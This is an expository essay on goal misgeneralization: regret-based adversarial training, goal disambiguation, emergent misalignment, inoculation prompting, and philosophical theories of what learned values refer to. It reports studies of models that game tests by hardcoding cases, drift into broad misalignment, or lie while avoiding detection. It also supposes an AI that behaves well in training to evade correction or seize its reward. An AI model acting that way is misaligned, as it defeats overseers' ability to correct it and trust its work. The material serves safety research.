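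Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that the designer couldn't change the training mazes or measure the true reward in new ones. They recorded the agent, without training it, in mazes with the cheese in random places, and had GPT-4 choose the better of two recordings. They trained a new reward function on about 1,800 such comparisons and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

They did this for ten sizes of the area in which the cheese could appear. For seven of the sizes, the agent got more reward in random test mazes than an ordinarily trained agent, and for the other three it got about the same. Reward did not improve when the cheese was always in the same spot. A new reward function can't help much in that case, because an agent that goes to the corner and one that goes to the cheese do the same thing and get the same reward. Even if someone else notices the proxy, the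 agent has to train on some mazes where going to the corner and going to the cheese are different.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so a rare case that separates the goal from its proxy has little effect. Suppose a game has 1,000 mazes, and a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the corner in 998 mazes, somewhere else in one, and sealed off by walls in the last. One policy always goes to the corner and never gets lost. Another goes to the cheese wherever it is, but gets lost 1% of the time. The first policy averages a reward of 0.998 and the second about 0.989, so ordinary training favors the first.

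| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the cheese in the corner (998 mazes) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Reward with the cheese elsewhere (1 maze) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reward with the cheese sealed off (1 maze) | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0 |
| Highest regret | 1 | 0.01 |

The mouse that goes to the corner has the higher average reward. Even a mouse that always found the cheese would average 0.999, only 0.001 more than the first mouse, and training could easily stop before so small a difference became detectable.

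*Regret* is the reward that the best possible policy would get in a level, minus the reward that the actual policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the actual policy, and V is the expected reward. The maximum is over all possible policies π′. In the maze with the cheese elsewhere, the best policy gets a reward of 1 and the mouse that goes to the corner gets 0, so that mouse's regret is 1. In the sealed maze, both mice have a regret of 0 because no policy could do better.

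The *minimax regret* objective is to make the highest regret as low as possible. It strongly favors the mouse that goes to the cheese, whose regret is never above 0.01. The lowest reward wouldn't distinguish the two mice, since both get 0 in the sealed maze.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about each objective. The theorem about average reward assumes that total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and that training ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of separating levels in training is no more than ε, that policy may pursue only the proxy. It loses at most 1 in each separating level, so its average falls by no more than the share of those levels. Such a policy can do very badly later if separating levels become common.

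The theorem shows that the failure is possible under average reward, but it doesn't model the learner's biases, so it doesn't show that the failure will happen. Earlier experiments on simplicity bias give good reason to expect it when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal.

The theorem about regret guarantees that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward, whatever mixture of the game's levels it later encounters. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level. The guarantee is somewhat weaker if the policy can't see the whole level.

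### Searching for high-regret levels

A second program, called the *adversary*, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. The designers don't have to specify the proxy. For example, an agent that goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those mazes more often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, which made the corner and the dish proxies for it. The third game was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to produce the intended behavior in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is evidently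 not a general rule.

One adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A second also made small random changes to those levels. In the corner game, both adversaries kept the agent from learning the proxy when only 1% of levels separated it from the cheese, and some versions worked with fewer. When the second adversary could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every share of such levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

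The weaker versions failed once levels that separate the intended goal from its proxies became too rare. An adversary that only replays levels can't use one it has never drawn, and the changes made to levels in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could, the adversary sometimes prevented the failure even though none of the original levels were separating.

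Measuring regret is a harder problem. The exact calculation used a program that solved each maze, which isn't possible for most real tasks. The practical version replaces the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent has ever got in that level. In the example with 1,000 mazes, the mouse that goes to the corner always gets 0 when the cheese is elsewhere. Its estimated regret is then also 0, so the adversary can't distinguish that maze from the one with the cheese sealed off. The mouse has to find the cheese by accident at least once before the adversary can identify the problem.

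In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely gets a high reward by accident, because doing so takes many steps and the separating levels have few chests. Training with the adversary that changes levels did worse there than ordinary training when regret had to be estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI advances, since more capable systems should also make more capable adversaries. It is plausible that such adversaries would be better at finding levels, but better search won't help if the regret estimates are wrong.

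### Asking which goal is meant

A learner can also form several hypotheses about its goal and ask a person to choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, did this with image classifiers. In one of their datasets, the labeled pictures always showed waterbirds against water and land birds against land. The researchers gave one network two outputs, called heads, and trained both to label these pictures correctly.

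They also gave it unlabeled pictures in which birds and backgrounds appeared in all combinations. On these, training pushed the two heads to give statistically independent answers by reducing their *mutual information*:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here a and b are the two heads' answers, and the sum is over all pairs of answers. I is 0 when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. If training rewarded disagreement instead, one head could reverse the other's answer on every unlabeled picture while using the same feature.

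A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that does better on them. On the hardest combination of bird and background, this method was right 82.4% of the time. Two networks trained independently and combined in the usual way were right 34.8% of the time. Using the same kind of labels to choose between two such networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

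Lee and colleagues also used the pairs of digits and vehicles, where ordinary networks had relied entirely on the digit. One label was enough to find the head that used the vehicle. A person could also choose the head without a new label by looking at a map of which part of the picture each head used. The method is less reliable on other data. For hair color in celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the hardest group was 55%, while two other methods reached 77% and 81% when the researchers tuned them with information about the groups.

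The company Aligned AI built a test that closely resembles the smile problem. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes photographs of smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". A classifier trained on these might learn to read the expression or the text. The task is to learn both, using unlabeled pictures in which some words and faces don't match, and then ask a person which was intended. The company's own method got more than 90% of both classifications right when only 10% of the unlabeled pictures were mismatched. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing can score 75%.

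Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar algorithm to CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins but received no information about reward. The algorithm compared what the agent had seen in these levels with the rewarded moments in training and produced two hypotheses, "reach the right end" and "get the coin". A person looked at one picture for each and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward.

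| CoinRun agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the one a person chose | 71.70% |

The agent that pursued both hypotheses improved without asking anyone. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though some of those levels may have been too hard for it. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how much it depends on choices that suit this game.

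All of these methods need unlabeled examples that distinguish the candidate goals, and a learner that represents both goals. For example, a CoinRun agent that doesn't represent the coin can't notice that the coin has moved. Trinh and Nguyen let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the agents used their internal state to decide whether to ask, they asked only after they had already made a mistake.

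Results for language reward models are also mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses earlier findings that using several reward models often makes it harder for an AI to exploit their errors, especially if the models already differed before they learned from human ratings. But errors that all the models share remain. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that asking people about examples on which such models disagreed worked no better than asking about random ones. Disagreement helped Lee and colleagues because they had trained their model's heads to rely on different features.

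### Where separating cases run out

An adversary, a language model or a set of hypotheses can reveal proxies that the designer hasn't thought of, but only using the cases available to it. Suppose every maze has gray walls and the mouse has come to value gray walls. An adversary that can move the cheese but not repaint the walls will never expose this proxy.

The reward must also be correct in the cases that separate the intended goal from its proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare situations. An adversary could then make the problem worse. If a smile detector rewards forced smiles, an AI that ignores them gets 0 when it could have got 1, so the adversary measures a regret of 1 and fills the training with forced smiles. The AI would then learn to value smiles faster than without the adversary. Mistaken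 rewards also favor a desire for reward itself.

For some pairs of concepts, a supervisor can't give the right reward in the case that separates them. An undetected lie separates lying from getting caught lying, but a supervisor who hasn't detected a lie doesn't know to penalize it. If she rewards convincing answers, she may even reward the lie.

She could set a trap by asking a question whose answer she secretly knows. If the AI lies and she penalizes it, it has both lied and been caught, so the penalty still fits both concepts. Traps could still make the AI lie less, whether or not it comes to value honesty, by teaching it that lies that look safe often aren't. But if it learns to recognize traps, it can go on lying elsewhere. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* similarly argues that an AI rewarded for correct answers when the supervisor knows them may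 learn to give either correct answers or answers she will think are correct.

One way around this is to base the reward partly on what the AI is thinking. A tool that could read its thoughts might detect an intention to deceive even when the lie fooled everyone. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI will need such rewards, and that rewards based only on outward behavior will always lead to badly misaligned systems. He calls the second claim bold and argues for it elsewhere. But he expects many schemes that reward an AI for its thoughts to fail. The detector would itself be a reward function, and the AI could come to value thoughts that the detector misreads.

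Other situations that would separate the intended goal from its proxies are too dangerous to create. Researchers usually train an agent, watch what it does, and, if it does the wrong thing, switch it off and change the reward or the environment. This worked for CoinRun, and it would work for the boat that spun in circles to collect points. Byrnes expects it to stop working once an AI can plan well enough to anticipate the fix. An AI with the wrong goal could then behave well during training to avoid correction.

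A designer also can't test whether an AI wants to kill its operator or take control of its own reward signal by letting it do so. She can stage these opportunities safely in a simulation. But a simulation that the AI can recognize introduces a new proxy, because a penalty for seizing power there fits "don't seize power" and "don't seize power in a simulation" equally well.

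## What language models learn from ambiguous training signals

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which teaches it many concepts. They then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Those examples are often consistent with more than one lesson. For instance, if an example shows an assistant giving a trusting user a program with a hidden security flaw, the model could learn to write flawed code, or to harm the people it works for.

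Most experiments on ambiguous training signals teach a language model to imitate example answers, so they involve no reward or learned value function. They still test which concept a model learns when several fit the training data.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.

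Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code but changed the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. These models showed almost no broad misalignment, apparently because the request gave the assistant a harmless reason to write flawed code.

Later results make this comparison less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the classroom training with GPT-4.1. The model behaved well on the usual questions, but when they worded the questions like the classroom requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

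Nadaf used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and could not reproduce the original difference. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on plain insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the classroom version. The first training update pushed slightly harder towards misalignment for the plain version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both.

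Training on harmless examples can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this effect when they trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats even these answers as expressions of ill will. A broader concept, such as a speaker who rejects what most people like, would also fit the examples.

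The order and pace of training seem to matter less here than they could. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

### Changing the lesson with an instruction

Tan and colleagues also found a way to control which of two habits a model learns without changing the example answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

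They call this *inoculation prompting* and explain it by how surprising the training text is. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, so an example's push towards a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, which is about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still learns them.

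This resembles blocking, in which little is learned about a new cue when another cue present already predicts the outcome. Another experiment, on a smaller Qwen model, is even closer to blocking because it has the same two stages. Tan and colleagues first taught the model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as mentioning Spanish directly. Adding "You are Alice" reduced the learning of capitals, but less than a direct instruction did.

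The method also works on insecure code. When every training example carried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 showed far less broad misalignment when tested. It still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so it had learned that behavior without most of the broader misalignment. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any bad behavior had no such effect.

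Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a proxy. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0 to 2. The test data reversed the pattern. Training with an instruction to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Instructions about something else, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

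The training data contained no bad reviews that mentioned ambiance, so the instruction worked without any examples that separated ambiance from sentiment. But the researchers had to know the proxy to name it, and the wording can matter a great deal. In a test meant to keep a small Gemma model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

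If surprise is the right explanation, the instructions that most strongly bring out the unwanted behavior before training should work best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behavior and how well it worked in four of the five cases they checked. The fifth case was a Qwen model that had never learned to follow instructions. None of the instructions made it produce the behavior, yet using them in training still helped. The instructions may have made the behavior less surprising without making it likely enough to appear, or something besides surprise may be involved.

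### Lessons tied to a context

An inoculated model can still learn to show the unwanted behavior in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, nine of the ten almost never gave their name as Hitler, but when the test included the instruction, those nine gave it nearly every time. Some of them also gave it after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

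Two other common remedies, mixing in harmless examples and training on harmless examples afterwards, can also leave misalignment that depends on context.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% (one question, about a fishing trip) |
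| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The recipes show that separating cases can teach a model something nobody intended. The safe recipes rule out "always cause harm", but they are consistent with both "poison fish dishes" and the broader "cause harm when fish are involved". The model partly learned the broader rule, since it also gave misaligned advice about getting rich in the maritime industry. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better, leaving a small rate of 0.41%, compared with zero for an untrained model.

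These results fit Pearce's theory of animal learning fairly well. In that theory, a response spreads to new situations according to how similar they are to old ones. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the unwanted behavior when it produces internal activity closer to that of the original instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone. It may also explain why opposite instructions bring the behavior back, since they mention the same things.

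Making up a new word for the training context didn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned a "quarantine" token that marked the unsafe material in an earlier phase of training. Every tested instruction containing the token increased misalignment afterwards. Instructions that negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms often did too.

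### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Inoculation adds an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behavior. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) instead removed one in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a model could pass that test only by writing in a special case for it, a form of *reward hacking*. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case, and it wrote one 28% of the time.

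They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and the preceding reasoning, but left out the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before this training. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell.

The honest answers fit the lesson "solve the problem correctly", but the reasoning also fits "think about how to pass the tests". Half of the reasoning samples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The instruction, when present, explained this attention to the tests, so without it the model had to learn the attention as a habit.

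The effect depended on how often the model hacked before training. The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader objected that training favors whatever change most easily makes the model produce the same words, which may not strengthen the computation that first produced them. The objection seems right about hidden computations. But in this case the text that the model learned to imitate included the reasoning, so it would be surprising if none of it had carried over. Training on the answers alone would test Turner's view better, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable.

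A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that hacking led to broader misalignment there too, and that inoculation, an instruction that permits the cheating, substantially reduced this misalignment. A model that cheats on a task can learn that it is a cheater, or that cheating is acceptable on this task, and the instruction makes the second lesson more likely. Further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in some contexts.

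In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which may make inoculation safer. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with an inoculation instruction on obvious lies written by either GPT-4.1 or another model. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own lies, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. But Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit from training on its own answers.

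### Removing a concept during training

If researchers can find the broad concept inside the model, they can try to make it unavailable, so that training has to use a different one. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, first after a description of the speaker as reckless and then after one of the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent the kind of speaker. Much the same directions appeared in four unrelated subjects, and they existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

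Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training, the rate fell to 0%, while removing random directions instead gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used a concept the model already had.

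However, the model didn't switch to the narrower lesson. The share of answers that gave the bad advice it had been trained on fell from 90% to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of being a reckless speaker. The two measurements also overlap, because both use the same score for how aligned an answer is.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler method on Llama-3.1-8B and did separate the two lessons. They compared the model before and after it learned to give bad financial advice, and found 20 internal features that could both cause and reverse its broad misalignment. They then repeated the training with an added penalty:

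L_total = L + λΣ max(0, z − z₀)²

L is the ordinary training loss, z is a feature's activity, z₀ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This form applies to features that misalignment strengthens. For features it weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Across six kinds of training data, the penalty cut broad misalignment by 93% on average and reduced the trained behavior by only about 4%. But broad misalignment gradually returned with longer training. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce it, and penalizing those too kept the rate lower. The effect of disconnecting a proxy from a value function can also fade with longer training.

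The method of removal also matters. Nadaf describes a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that pushed a model's activity away from the misaligned speaker during training instead of removing the direction. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push. They ran that version only once, but the result suggests that pressure against a concept may not always weaken it.

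### From language models to a brain-like AI

Byrnes thinks nobody can extrapolate from language models to a brain-like AI, because language models learn mostly by imitation. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that learns to predict what a helpful person would write will write it, but a person doesn't start talking like a rude neighbor just from learning to predict what the neighbor will say. Byrnes grants that imitation may explain why chatbots follow instructions in a common-sense way. But he thinks it also keeps them from figuring out things far beyond what people already know, so a more capable system couldn't rely on it.

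The same argument could apply to language models' bad behavior. On one account of emergent misalignment, the training examples are evidence about who is writing, and the model learns to write as that person would on every subject. This wouldn't happen to a value function, because it doesn't imitate an author. On another account, the update strengthens internal directions that serve the narrow task and also happen to affect other behavior. That could easily happen in a value function, because credit spreads between overlapping concepts.

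Nadaf tested a prediction of the first account, that the same amount of bad data should do more harm if it covers more subjects. Data on four subjects made 26.9% of answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A more sensitive measure, the probability of misaligned answers, showed a reliable effect, but the effect reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, so the test is inconclusive.

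The main reply to Byrnes is that pretraining supplies the kind of concepts a value function would use as inputs, since the world model in his own design also learns mostly by prediction. Suppose a faulty reward fires whenever an AI writes flawed code for a trusting user. The concepts "flawed code" and "harming the user" are both active, so they share the credit. If "harming the user" gets a quarter of the credit, a plan to give someone harmful medical advice scores 0.25, even though no reward involved medicine. If the user had asked for the flawed code, "harming the user" would not have been active and would have gained no credit. This produces, without any imitation, the result that Betley and colleagues first reported.

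Some direct evidence supports the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The concepts a model already has therefore seem to influence how it generalizes from narrow training. Anthropic's study also slightly weakens the contrast with imitation, since its models learned to hack from reward, though only after learning from human text.

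The remedies probably carry over to value functions less well than the failure does. Inoculation can prevent a language model from learning one lesson while it still learns another, because the model gets a separate error for each possible word. It can already predict Spanish and still have a large error on capitals. A value function gets one error for the whole thought. If an announcement already predicts the reward for a happy smile, the error is small for both "smile" and "happiness", and neither gains much value. Inoculation did work with reward in Anthropic's training, but that training changed how the model chose its words, and a value function doesn't choose words.

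## Whether reward settles what a learned value refers to

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the wall to work out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. A test like that can rule out one candidate, but there are always others that fit everything the agent has done. Philosophers of language and mind met this problem decades earlier, and some concluded that no amount of evidence could solve it.

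### Gavagai, grue and quus

W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit hops by and someone says "Gavagai." The linguist translates this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since neither is ever present without the other. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim behind the linguist's choice, that a short word probably names a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine thought the maxim was practical but had no objective basis. According to EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that two translations can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still not be equivalent. If he was right, even knowing everything an AI would ever do might not reveal what its concepts refer to.

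Nelson Goodman made a different point in 1955 with an invented color word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a chosen date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" seems needlessly complicated only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". So if a learner prefers simple rules, which rule it picks depends on the concepts it already has.

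In a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past sums fit both rules. You could reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, but a disposition only shows what you will say. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so this reply leaves open what makes an answer correct.

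*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to transformers, the networks behind most language models. The paper grants that built-in biases can lead a model to the right rule but denies that this answers Kripke. His own solution was that a way of continuing is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. People face such correction all the time, but a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments about a set of cases. A hand-coded smile detector is fixed in the same way. Hibbard's later proposal, to reward a machine for agreeing with people about classifications, is closer to Kripke's solution, although the machine would still have to work out who belongs to the community.

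### Flies, food and small dark things

According to a simple theory of what thoughts are about, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your thought of a cat, so under this theory the thought represents "cats or crumpled paper", and you made no mistake. The same is true of anything else that triggers the thought, so error is impossible. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the *disjunction problem*.

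*Teleological* theories allow for error by appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that an organ can have a function it fails to perform, because its function depends on what earlier organs of its kind did that led to such organs existing now. A brain state could likewise have the function of signaling cats and malfunction when paper triggers it.

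The standard test case is a frog. When something small, dark and moving passes, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its tongue darts out. In the frog's natural habitat, such things are usually flies, and flies are food. The signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a drifting seed has made a mistake if the signal means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

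Fodor argued that evolution can't determine whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If the two always went together, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. This works for hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog got food by detecting small dark moving things. Both properties helped to preserve the mechanism. Karen Neander gives the example of a gene that altered an antelope's hemoglobin, which increased its oxygen uptake, which let it move to higher ground with richer pasture. Every step helped the gene survive, so it is hard to pick one as its function.

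The case of smiles and happiness is more like the frog's than the heart's. In training, happiness caused the smiles and the smiles triggered the reward, so both are part of the causal chain that gave the AI's concept its value.

### From the frog to the smile

Suppose an AI highly values a concept that was active whenever it saw somebody smile, and all those people were happy. Teleological theories differ on whether the concept refers to smiles or to happiness.

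Fred Dretske argued that a state represents whatever it acquired the function of indicating. His test case was an ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet can lure it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. Dretske saw that the magnets might be misrepresenting where oxygen is low, or might only be representing the local magnetic field, which they get right. He suggested in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. On this view, an AI that first recognizes happiness by smiles, later by tone of voice and then by what people write would have a concept that represents happiness, because its list of signs isn't fixed. Barry Loewer objected that an animal's list is complete when it dies, because it stops learning. By the same reasoning, an AI's list would be complete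 as soon as engineers stopped training it.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey's call, whose meaning depends on when the other monkeys' response to it would be appropriate. In the frog, the prey-catching system uses the signal, and it helped frogs survive only when food was there, so the signal means "food". In the AI, the planner uses the concept. Training preserved the planner's habits because they earned reward, which they did only when the detector registered a smile. The concept would then mean something like "smile in front of the detector". But designers also choose which AIs to keep. If they kept this one because its users were happy, the concept could mean "happiness" under the same theory.

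Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan with a story about the kimu, imaginary color-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that responds to red, which they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the mechanism represents places without snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly join them. Similarly, an AI might pass by a happy person to reach a forced smile, even though its designers had kept it because it made people happy. Saying that the AI values happiness would not help anyone predict this.

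Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, summarizes the 2017 version of Neander's theory as the claim that a state has the content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving". Happiness does affect the AI's camera, because it causes smiles. When causes form a chain like this, Neander asks which response served as a means to the other. Vision, for example, responds to light as a means of responding to the objects that reflect it, so it represents the objects. When a smile detector gave the reward, responding to happiness earned the AI no more than responding to smiles did, so its concept would refer to smiles. This stretches her theory, which covers perception rather than learned concepts.

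These verdicts assume that reward shaped the concept itself, as it did in the CoinRun network. In Byrnes's design, prediction shapes the concepts, and reward only gives some of them value. Suppose the AI acquired a "happiness" variable because it improved predictions, such as that happy people will stay and talk while people with forced smiles will look at their watches. In that case, training favored responding to happiness, and responding to smiles was one way to do that. By Neander's test, the variable refers to happiness even if a smile detector produced every reward. In such a learner, reward mostly determines which concept gains value and has little to do with what the concept refers to.

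David Lewis offered a different kind of answer in the 1980s. He thought some properties are more *natural* than others because they mark real divisions in the world, and that natural properties are more eligible to be what a word or thought refers to. This idea, called *reference magnetism*, favors green over grue and addition over quus, and it would rule out "smiles before 2030 and frowns afterwards" as the content of the AI's concept. It does much less to separate smiles from happiness, since neither is an artificial combination. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calls the judgment that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile an "unnatural category", because its boundary depends on many human values. The reward signal in the AI's hardware has a much sharper boundary, so reference magnetism could even favor the wrong candidate. Whether learners prefer the categories that people find natural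 is a separate, empirical question.

### Desire as what the reward system treats as a reward

Theories of mental content apply to any thought, but some philosophers have asked specifically what makes a state a desire for one thing rather than another. David Papineau answers that a desire is for the effect that led past selection to favor it. This account has trouble explaining how people can want sex but not children, since evolution may have favored the desire for sex because it led to children.

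The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes Timothy Schroeder's theory that an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning. The theory developed from Dretske's view that desires determine what drives such learning. The encyclopedia grants that the theory seems outlandish at first, because under it a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires. Schroeder draws on neuroscience to defend it, arguing that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, including action and pleasure.

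Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly that is much like the smile problem. Juan, a beginner, is dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back at the right moment, she smiles, and his brain releases a learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder write that the reward might be the smile "or what it signifies". On their theory, Juan probably wants her approval for its own sake, and wants the smile as an instance of it. But the smile and the approval arrived together, so the learning signal alone can't show which of them his brain treated as the reward. The theory defines a desire for p in terms of representations of p, so it needs a separate theory of what those representations represent, which is the problem of the frog again.

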